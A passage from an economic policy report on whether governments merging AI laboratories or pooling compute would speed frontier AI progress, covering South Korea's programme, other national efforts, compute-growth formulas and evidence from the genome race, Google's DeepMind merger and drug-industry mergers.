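The Korean government is changing the amount of computing power and the number of teams at the same time. In the last round of the contest, each of the three teams receives about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Giving all of those chips to one team would triple its government-supplied computing power. The frontier project would instead give one team 10*s* times what each team receives in the contest, where *s* is the speed of a Vera Rubin chip relative to a B200. Combining the teams' chips accounts for a factor of 3 of that increase, and newer and more numerous chips account for the remaining factor of 10*s*/3, which would be 10 if *s* were 3.

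A successful model in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence on whether merging teams speeds up research. Dividing the same 10,000 chips between two competing companies would also give each several times what it has now. To separate the effect of merging from the effect of having more chips, the ministry would have had to combine the three teams' existing chips under one project in 2026 or give the larger purchase to several rivals, and it is doing neither. A contest winner that stayed outside the frontier project would also be a poor comparison, because the government would give it about a tenth as many chips, and slower ones.

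A government that pools resources to catch up has to count the time it spends organising the pool, and Korea provides evidence of how long that can take. The contest will have taken about 20 months from its launch to the choice of its two winners. The frontier project will have taken 11 months from the first planning in April 2026 to the start of development. Companies kept working during that time, but 11 months is longer than Epoch AI's average estimate of China's lag behind the United States.

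Motif's result also weakens the case that size is the main obstacle. The company joined after the ministry had picked its first five teams, but it beat three larger groups on the index by at least ten points. One model on one index is limited evidence, and Motif still fell well short of the frontier. But the result suggests that a government choosing a single national team in August 2025 could easily have missed the strongest one.

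### Japan, Switzerland, Europe, India and Saudi Arabia

Other governments have pooled different resources. The table gives one result for each, with training compute estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Effort | What it pools | Compute | Result and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's LLM-jp | Researchers from universities and companies | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A 172-billion-parameter model, December 2024 |
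| Switzerland's Apertus | Two federal universities and the national supercomputer | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips | A 70-billion-parameter model, September 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European organisations | Time on European public supercomputers | Test models of about two billion parameters by the end of 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised chips from private suppliers | More than 38,000 chips by late 2025, with 4,096 assigned to the start-up Sarvam | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, February 2026 |
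| Saudi Arabia's Humain | State-held AI companies, data centres and models | 18,000 Nvidia chips in its first announced order | A 34-billion-parameter Arabic model, August 2025 |

Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which leads LLM-jp, reported that its model did better on Japanese tests than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was then two years old. In December 2025 the Japanese government was planning a much larger project, with around 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years for a new company involving SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. The company was to build a model with about a trillion parameters. This plan is closer to Korea's frontier project than to the Japanese computing consortia of the 1970s and 1980s, in which companies kept their own products.

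Apertus is the most informative of these cases because its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. On their general tests, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that was then 14 months old. Apertus used roughly one and a half times as much training compute as Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a far stronger model released two months later, so a lack of pooled chips cannot explain the gap between them. Moonshot had a more efficient design and more experience of training models to reason, while the Swiss team chose to leave out data whose owners objected to its use. The team wanted a transparent, lawful model that covered more than 1,000 languages, and did not set out to match the frontier.

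The European Union has not yet produced a joint frontier model. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, spread across 20 organisations. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring the continent's leading developers together. Mistral, a private French company, released a 675-billion-parameter open-weight model in December 2025, trained on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Europe's public computing sites could support a training run of that size, but a consortium would have to agree on one design and give one team most of a supercomputer's capacity.

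India pools chips without merging the companies that use them. Private cloud companies supply the chips, the government pays part of the cost, and start-ups and researchers apply for time on them. Sarvam, an Indian start-up, said its model beat DeepSeek's R1 on several tests. Sarvam's model was much smaller than R1, so this was an achievement in efficiency, but by the company's own comparison it had matched an open-weight model released 13 months earlier.

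Humain comes closest to a merger. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created it in May 2025 to bring the country's AI businesses under one company, and in October the state oil company, Aramco, agreed in principle to contribute its AI assets in return for a minority stake. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that a government agency had started developing. Humain's main advantages are money, electricity and land for data centres. In February 2026 it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, which gave it a stake in a frontier laboratory but did not improve its own models.

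### Downloading a model instead

None of these programmes has clearly narrowed its country's lag behind the best open-weight models. Apertus and Sarvam's model each matched open-weight models that were more than a year old. Motif is the most likely exception, but the ministry compared it with closed American models, and Ryu's new target implies that he still considers Korea behind China's best open models.

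Suppose the best open-weight model is *m* months behind the frontier and a country needs *a* months to adapt it to local languages and uses. A national programme gives the country a more capable model only if the programme's model is less than *m* + *a* months behind the frontier. Epoch AI put *m* at about four months in early 2026. If adaptation takes two months, the national model has to be less than six months behind. If it would be 11 months behind without pooling, pooling has to save more than five months to produce a better model than the one the country could download and adapt.

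Singapore has taken this route. Its national programme, AI Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers in Tokyo have improved Meta's Llama models by training them further on Japanese text. Both efforts needed far less compute than training a large model from scratch. Korea's originality rule barred this approach, which is partly why Choi's suggestion of upgrading existing models would be hard to apply within the contest.

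A country behind the frontier may have reasons besides speed to run its own programme. Developers can stop publishing their weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, its most capable model at the time. Buyers may also worry that a foreign model has hidden weaknesses or gives politically slanted answers, and they cannot easily check its training data. A domestic programme trains engineers who could take over if access to foreign models ended. Countries already face this risk with closed models. Bae admitted in October that Korea had no access to Mythos, according to 이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*.

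Those are arguments for insurance, and a government can accept a slower model in exchange. But a country that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer never publishes another. The country would fall behind gradually, and could fund a smaller team to maintain and improve the model. To justify 4.7 trillion won on grounds of speed, Korea's frontier project will have to do better than a smaller team could with a downloaded model. If the project meets Ryu's target and China's developers are still publishing their weights, Korea will have built a model about as good as one it could have downloaded.

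## How much faster could pooled compute make frontier research?

South Korea's developers are short of chips, but the leading American laboratories each have the equivalent of at least half a million, and some have well over a million. Merging the laboratories would create a pool several times larger than any one laboratory's current stock. How much time this would save depends on how fast each laboratory's stock is growing, since each would eventually reach the size of the pool by itself.

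### The head start from one larger training run

Suppose *n* laboratories have equal training compute, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of *G* a year. A merged project could train a model with *n* times as much compute straight away. A single laboratory would need *t* years to reach the same size, where *Gᵗ* = *n*, so the merged project is ahead by

*t* = ln(*n*)/ln(*G*)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts *G* at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. If *G* is 5, pooling compute would bring a one-off gain of one year for five laboratories, about eight months for three and about five months for two. Across the range, the gain for five laboratories would be between 11 and 14 months.

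The formula assumes that the laboratories are equal, that one training run can use all their chips, and that researchers have the data and tested software for a much larger run. It also assumes that merging them takes no time away from research.

The laboratories do not have equal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five American developers were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each developer, with *G* at 5.

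| Laboratory | H100 equivalents | Size of the pool relative to the laboratory | Head start from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.1 times | 12 months |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 6.2 times | 14 months |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 10 times | 17 months |

The best-supplied laboratories set the pace of frontier research, so nine months is a fairer estimate than a year. The estimate is still uncertain because Google DeepMind might have had as many as 2.5 million, which would make the gain over DeepMind less than eight months.

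Using all these chips in one run would be harder than the formula implies, because they are spread across many sites and slow links between sites hold up training. If engineers could use only one site, the laboratory that already had the largest site would gain nothing from pooling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so a government that took over both companies would not own most of the machines they use.

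Laboratories also have more chips than they use in any single training run. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, could have done about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 12 times the compute of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI could therefore train a much larger model without merging with anyone, by taking chips away from experiments and customers.

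Scaling up also takes time, whatever the budget. Epoch AI points out that a much larger run needs preliminary experiments and test runs, and thinks this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected. If a merger stopped frontier training for three months while staff moved and rewrote software, the nine-month lead over OpenAI would shrink to six months. Slow negotiations would do less harm, because the laboratories could keep working until they merged.

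The head start would be longer if growth in training compute slowed, as it may. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, *G* would be about 3.6 and five equal laboratories would gain 15 months by merging. If the largest runs grew only as fast as sales of new AI computing power, which are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the gain would be 21 months. In either case, the merged project's first model would be no better, but separate laboratories would take longer to match it.

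### From compute to capability

Growth in compute accounts for only part of each year's AI progress, because researchers also find ways to get more out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's capability index to estimate the effect of compute. Its figures imply that multiplying training compute by *n* adds about 6.5 ln(*n*) points to a model's score.

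Five times the compute would therefore add 10.5 points. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so this is roughly nine months' progress. The more realistic pool, 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, would add about eight points, or seven months' progress.

Even seven months may be a slight overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year as methods improve. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, this would predict a rise of about 17.6 points a year. The models have gained less than that, so 6.5 may be too high.

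Some improvements in method work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that progress in pretraining was worth a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 for small ones. If that is right, a merged project could get more out of existing ideas than a smaller laboratory.

### Would merged teams find ideas faster?

Merging could also speed up the research itself. Suppose each laboratory does one unit of research and already benefits from a share *s* of each rival's work. Its effective research input is then 1 + *s*(*n* − 1), while a merged project would have *n*. If progress rises with research input to the power *λ*, merging multiplies the speed of progress by

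[*n*/(1 + *s*(*n* − 1))]^*λ*

When *λ* is less than 1, doubling the research input less than doubles progress, for example because several people try the same idea. The table illustrates the result for five laboratories. Its figures are not estimates, because nobody has good measurements of *s* or *λ* at frontier laboratories.

| Share of rivals' work that each laboratory already gets (*s*) | *λ* = 0.25 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1 |
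|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain from merging depends heavily on spillovers between laboratories. If they already learn half of what they could from each other's work, merging all five speeds up progress by 29% when *λ* is 0.5, but if they already learn all of it, merging adds nothing.

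Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, which gives a hint about *s*. For the lag to be this short, useful knowledge must spread, or other researchers must rediscover it, fairly quickly. But the lag doesn't give a value for *s*, because a follower can match a model's results without learning how its developers got them.

These speed-ups look like growth-rate gains, but in a standard economic model of research they fade. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the improvement of algorithms as

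d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* *F*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. When *φ* is less than 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. A merger raises *F* once, so progress speeds up at first. Researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, and progress slows towards its former rate, which depends on how fast *F* is growing.

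In this model, the merged project ends up permanently ahead by ln(*m*)/ln(*H*) years, where *m* is the increase in effective research input and *H* is the factor by which research effort grows each year. *λ* affects how soon the project builds up this lead, but not its final size.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year, so *H* is 3. With five laboratories and *s* at 0.5, *m* is 1.67 and the eventual lead is between five and six months. With no spillovers, the lead would be nearly 18 months.

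They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. This return equals *λ*/(1 − *φ*), so the estimate alone is not enough to calculate *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, the model implies that the 29% speed-up would fall to about 15% after a year and 8% after two.

The return of 1 is a rough estimate. It divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, assuming that both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.

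The model would work differently if AI did enough of the research to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points between two of the company's models. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, but also that the effect is growing. If it passed 15% a point, a lead of a few months could become a widening gap in capability, and a one-off gain from merging would matter much more.

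### Researchers or experiments?

The gain also depends on which input is scarce, researchers or compute. The two are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. But if every new idea needs a large experiment to test it, they are complements, and adding researchers helps little without more compute.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate whether compute and research staff are substitutes or complements, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as the price of compute fell relative to wages. This gives an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

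Two versions of the model gave opposite results. When compute was measured as total research compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. When it was measured as the number of experiments near the size of the latest models that a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that they are almost perfect complements. The results differ because each calculation got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size got more expensive.

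Their data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

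Under the second version, merged laboratories would have to choose between training larger models and running more experiments. Five merged laboratories would have five times the researchers and compute of one. If they used the compute to train a model five times larger, each experiment near the frontier would also need five times as much compute, so they could run no more of them than a single laboratory could. The additional researchers would then contribute almost nothing. If they instead kept their models the same size, they could run five times as many experiments, but they would give up the head start from a larger training run.

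If the first version is right, this conflict mostly disappears. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not help decide which version is right. It acknowledges that experiment compute could hold back progress, but its model covers only how AI labour replaces human labour.

Laboratories could get better evidence by giving their teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for "both" would be a rough estimate of how much more progress two equal laboratories would make after merging than either made alone, assuming they had learned nothing from each other before.

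Data could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is progress in data, including better filtering of web text. Merging laboratories would add little web text, but it could add more of the expert answers and practice tasks they pay for, because these are less likely to overlap between laboratories.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

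In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a US national project could manage by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would pool most private AI compute and that spending would match the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of the economy, which meant $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

Epoch AI calculated the compute for a 100-day run in two ways. First, it assumed that the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. This gave about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Second, it extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

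Epoch AI estimated that a consolidated project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. It thought this would put the project up to two years ahead of the existing trend. Consolidation alone would put it about a year ahead, by multiplying the largest project's compute by four or five.

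The two-year figure assumes that training compute grows four times a year, which is an older estimate. At five times a year, the ordinary trend from Grok 3 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2028, only a year after the national project. Epoch AI's newer estimates of each laboratory's compute also put the gain from consolidation at 3.5 times rather than four or five.

Power is another doubtful part of the estimate. Epoch AI expected the 27 million H100 equivalents to need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. It thought this feasible because American companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. But 7.4 gigawatts is only about 270 watts for each H100 equivalent, which looks too low. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites now use nearly a gigawatt. At that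 rate the project would need about 18 gigawatts. More efficient chips should lower that figure by the end of 2027, though probably not to 7.4.

Epoch AI also warned that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and would cut off much of the chip supply. Heavy government buying could raise chip prices as well.

### What companies have spent since

Companies have since spent far more than the project would have cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as the larger version of the national project would spend in a year. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the $650 billion that Axios reported in February in *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

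They have bought chips quickly too. If the compute of the five laboratories in the table above grows three- to fourfold in 2026, they will have the equivalent of 18 to 25 million H100s by the end of the year. That would be close to the 27 million that Epoch AI expected a national project to have a year later.

Training runs have not grown as fast as this spending. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, which used about one four-hundredth of the national project's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Laboratories keep many details of their models secret, so there may have been larger runs. But the companies divide their chips between rival laboratories, experiments, customers and other products, whereas Epoch AI's scenario puts most of the chips into one run.

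Private spending is also larger than Apollo's when measured against the economy.

| Spending | Share of US national income |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4%, or 0.8% for the whole of NASA |
| Largest cloud companies' capital spending, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Investment in US data centres and their equipment, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Four largest companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | Slightly over 2% |
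| AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | About 3% |

The 2025 figure comes from *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026). The estimate for US data centres comes from Epoch AI. The planned 2026 share follows from Fortune (2026), which reported that $646 billion would be about 2% of national income. The worldwide figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

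The four companies' planned share is more than twice NASA's peak share, although the two are not strictly comparable. The companies build some of their data centres abroad and spend part of the money on things other than AI. Apollo's budget went towards a single goal and covered salaries and operations as well as equipment.

### What a government could still add

An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would now add only a third to the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend. A third more compute equals about two months of growth at current rates. The actual gain would be smaller at first, because the new chips would add to a large existing stock. The budget would matter much more to a single laboratory, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

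The supply of chips also limits how much compute more money can buy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Until suppliers expanded, part of any new public funding would go on higher prices.

A government could instead give a national project priority for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose adverts and social media posts. Taking enough chips from these users to double the merged project's compute would gain the project about another five months. But the other users would have less compute, and the government would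 have no authority over many of the chips abroad.

The market already moves some chips to the laboratories that want them most. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also gives a simple example in which Anthropic and OpenAI increase their share of the world's AI compute from 20% to about 80% within five years. If two equal companies had most of the compute, merging them would save only about five months of growth at current rates, because other companies would have little compute to add.

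A government might do more about power and permits. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is small compared with the total, but the effect could be larger if the cancelled projects included the best sites.

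Faster permits and priority for generating equipment could speed up compute growth at every laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that compute grew 3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. After three years, each laboratory would have 73% more compute than it otherwise would. That advantage would take about seven years to match the 3.5-fold jump from merging, so these measures would help more than a merger only in a long race.

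A government could also pay laboratories to stop serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, so stopping would double its research compute and put it about five months ahead. The government would have to replace the lost revenue, which helps pay for new chips, because investors would probably not let OpenAI go without it for long.

Public money would matter more if private investment weakened. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their results in late October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the quarter. A year earlier they had taken in $36 billion more than they spent. Google and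 Meta plan to raise money from investors.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if capital spending more than doubles annually. Judging by Slok's figures, analysts expect far slower growth, with the largest cloud companies spending about 3% of national income every year from 2027 to 2029.

If spending stayed flat, sales of new computing power would grow mainly through better chips, by about 1.5 times a year on recent trends. If growth in the largest training runs eventually slowed to that rate, a merged project with 3.5 times the compute of its largest member would be about three years ahead of that member in compute, instead of nine months.

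## What do rivalry and secrecy do to research speed?

A government that merged competing AI laboratories would end the rivalry between them and probably make their research more secret. Estimates of the value of pooled compute leave out both effects. Evidence on rivalry comes from genetics, Google and the drug industry. The most useful evidence on secrecy comes from patents that the US government withheld during the Second World War.

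### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort to determine the order of the three billion chemical letters in human DNA, began in 1990. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines founded Celera, a company that aimed to do the same job in three years. The public project's leaders then moved up their completion date and decided to publish a rough draft first.

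| Version of the genome | Plan before Celera | Plan after Celera's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public project's draft | No early draft | End of 2001, later spring 2000 | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 |
| Public project's finished sequence | 2005 | 2003 | Declared complete April 2003 |
| Celera's sequence | None | 2001 | Incomplete draft published February 2001 |

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers credit Celera's entry for the Human Genome Project's faster schedule. The public project finished about two years ahead of its original 2005 target, but Celera's effect could have been larger or smaller than that. The public laboratories had sequenced only a few per cent of the genome by early 1998, so they might well have missed the target without a competitor. But they also bought a much faster sequencing machine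 that Celera's parent company had just developed, and they would probably have bought it anyway. Some of the effect of rivalry came through extra money, as the Wellcome Trust, the charity paying for Britain's share of the work, roughly doubled its funding within days of Celera's announcement.

Celera also relied heavily on its competitor's data. Since 1996 the public laboratories had posted new sequences online within 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera had planned to read each stretch of DNA about ten times, because overlapping reads are needed to piece a genome together. But its own reads covered the genome only 5.1 times on average, and it added public data equivalent to another 2.9 times, or about 36% of the total.

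Three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera's draft depended too much on public data to be a fair test of the company's method. Celera's scientists disagreed, and in 2004 some of them published a version assembled from the company's reads alone. The public data allowed Celera to finish with about half the sequencing it had planned. Talks on working together in late 1999 failed over how long Celera could keep exclusive commercial rights.

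The genome race therefore combined competition with a large one-way spillover. It supports keeping a rival more than it supports keeping rivals' work separate.

### What Celera's exclusive rights cost

Celera let academics use its sequences for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any product. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project also sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest. Williams used these restrictions to measure whether temporary private control of a gene reduced later research on it.

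Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study, or about 6%. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

These gaps could be misleading, because the public project had targeted medically important genes and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that publications on a Celera gene rose when it entered the public domain and stayed higher. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publication counts did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the timing was close to random. Scientists knew less about the 2003 group for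 years afterwards, and the results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

Heidi Williams concluded that Celera's control of its gene sequence data reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20–30%. Some of that work may have moved to other genes, in which case the loss to genetics as a whole was smaller.

Williams's simplest comparison implies about 1,400 missing publications between 2001 and 2009, or roughly 2.5% of all those in her data, without adjusting for Celera's genes being less promising. She did not judge whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall, but if competition made the whole genome available even a year sooner, it probably sped up genetics more than Celera's restrictions slowed it down.

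### Google Brain and DeepMind

Under competitive pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged two leading AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind on 20 April 2023. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain, part of Google Research in California, had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger the company's latest move to avoid falling behind.

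Google's leaders said they were merging the company's AI research groups for speed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, predicted that one team with the company's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told staff that they needed simpler decisions and closer collaboration (Hassabis, 2023, *Announcing Google DeepMind*). Three years later, he said that even Google had lacked the compute for two frontier projects, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

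The merger pooled researchers and computing power for a single project, the Gemini family of models. According to Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, the teams had different code and working habits, and hundreds of people were trying to release Gemini that autumn. In April 2024 Google moved more model-building teams into the merged group. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai said this would put the work that needed the most computing power in one place. He also credited the original merger with speeding up Gemini, though he had ordered that merger himself.

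Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger and almost nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reported that the largest version had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 tests, but customers could not use that version until February 2024. In his note, Hassabis mentions several months of coordination before the merger, so the work took longer than seven and a half months.

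In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 model overtook its competitors, and Fortune (2025) declared that the company was no longer behind. By August 2026 Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese company, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive, and several leading researchers had left, including Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic.

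Google then recovered quickly. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the new model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led in late October with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Anthropic regained the lead a month later.

The merger's effect is hard to isolate in this record. Combining two equal groups' training compute doubles what one project can use, but at recent rates of growth compute doubles in about five months anyway, and Google's position has moved by more than that for other reasons. Nobody knows how DeepMind or Brain would have done alone with the same urgency and a larger budget. Google clearly caught up after the merger, but it did not gain a lasting lead.

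### Why Google is a poor model for a monopoly

Google merged its laboratories because a competitor had surprised it, and still had strong competitors afterwards. A national project that absorbed every American frontier laboratory would have no domestic competitor, although China might still provide some pressure.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google had given too little priority to writing code, and one of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025. Google could see the mistake because OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen differently and their models were doing better. By August 2026, another of the engineers described coding as a major focus at DeepMind. If the three companies had been one organisation with one set of priorities, its managers would have had no better coding model to compare theirs with, and they might have taken much longer to change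 course.

Competition also hurt Google, since its rivals hired away some of its best people. A national monopoly would largely avoid this, because researchers who wanted to work on frontier models in the United States would have nowhere else to go. But some would leave the field or the country, and nobody could leave for a domestic rival to try an idea the project had rejected.

Google's merger was also much easier than a national one would be. One company already owned both groups, and both could use its chips and data centres. A government would have to combine companies with different owners and customers.

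### Research after drug company mergers

Drug companies have merged often enough for researchers to compare many cases, and they leave a record of patents and clinical trials. Like AI, the drug industry needs expensive research with uncertain results.

*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) covers 65 drug company mergers that the European Commission reviewed. The companies spent less on research and patented less after merging. Their competitors also cut back, by more than 20% on average within four years. The comparison companies had been similar before the mergers, so these declines are a reason to doubt that a merger would speed up a whole field. But the mergers were all large enough to attract regulators, and such mergers are more likely than most to reduce competition.

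Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson reached a less negative result in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (2007), using data on 383 companies from 1988 to 2001. Large companies often merged because their patents were expiring and they had few new drugs coming. Companies in that position tended to grow more slowly whether they merged or not. Among companies similarly likely to merge, research spending changed by about the same amount in those that merged and those that didn't. Some of the decline after mergers may therefore come from earlier problems, but they also found no sign that mergers led to a large increase in research.

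*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracks more than 16,000 individual drug projects, which makes the cause easier to identify. A company that bought a project overlapping with one of its own drugs was about 23% less likely to continue developing it than a buyer without an overlapping drug. The study estimates that in 5–7% of acquisitions, the buyer wanted to stop a future competitor.

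Suppose an existing drug earns $400 million a year, and a new one would replace it and earn $500 million. An independent start-up would gain $500 million a year from finishing the new drug, but the owner of the old one would gain only $100 million. If finishing it cost the equivalent of $200 million a year, only the start-up would go ahead.

A state AI project would not have the same profit motive, but its leaders might still protect a method they had staked their reputations on. They might also close duplicate projects for good reason, as may have happened at the American chip consortium SEMATECH. Patents and spending fall whether projects are closed to protect a favoured method or to remove duplication, so the drug studies are stronger evidence that mergers reduce the number of research projects than that they delay the best result.

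### Large and small teams

Wu, Wang and Evans asked a related question in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and measured whether each one had changed the direction of later work or added to an existing line. Their disruption score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

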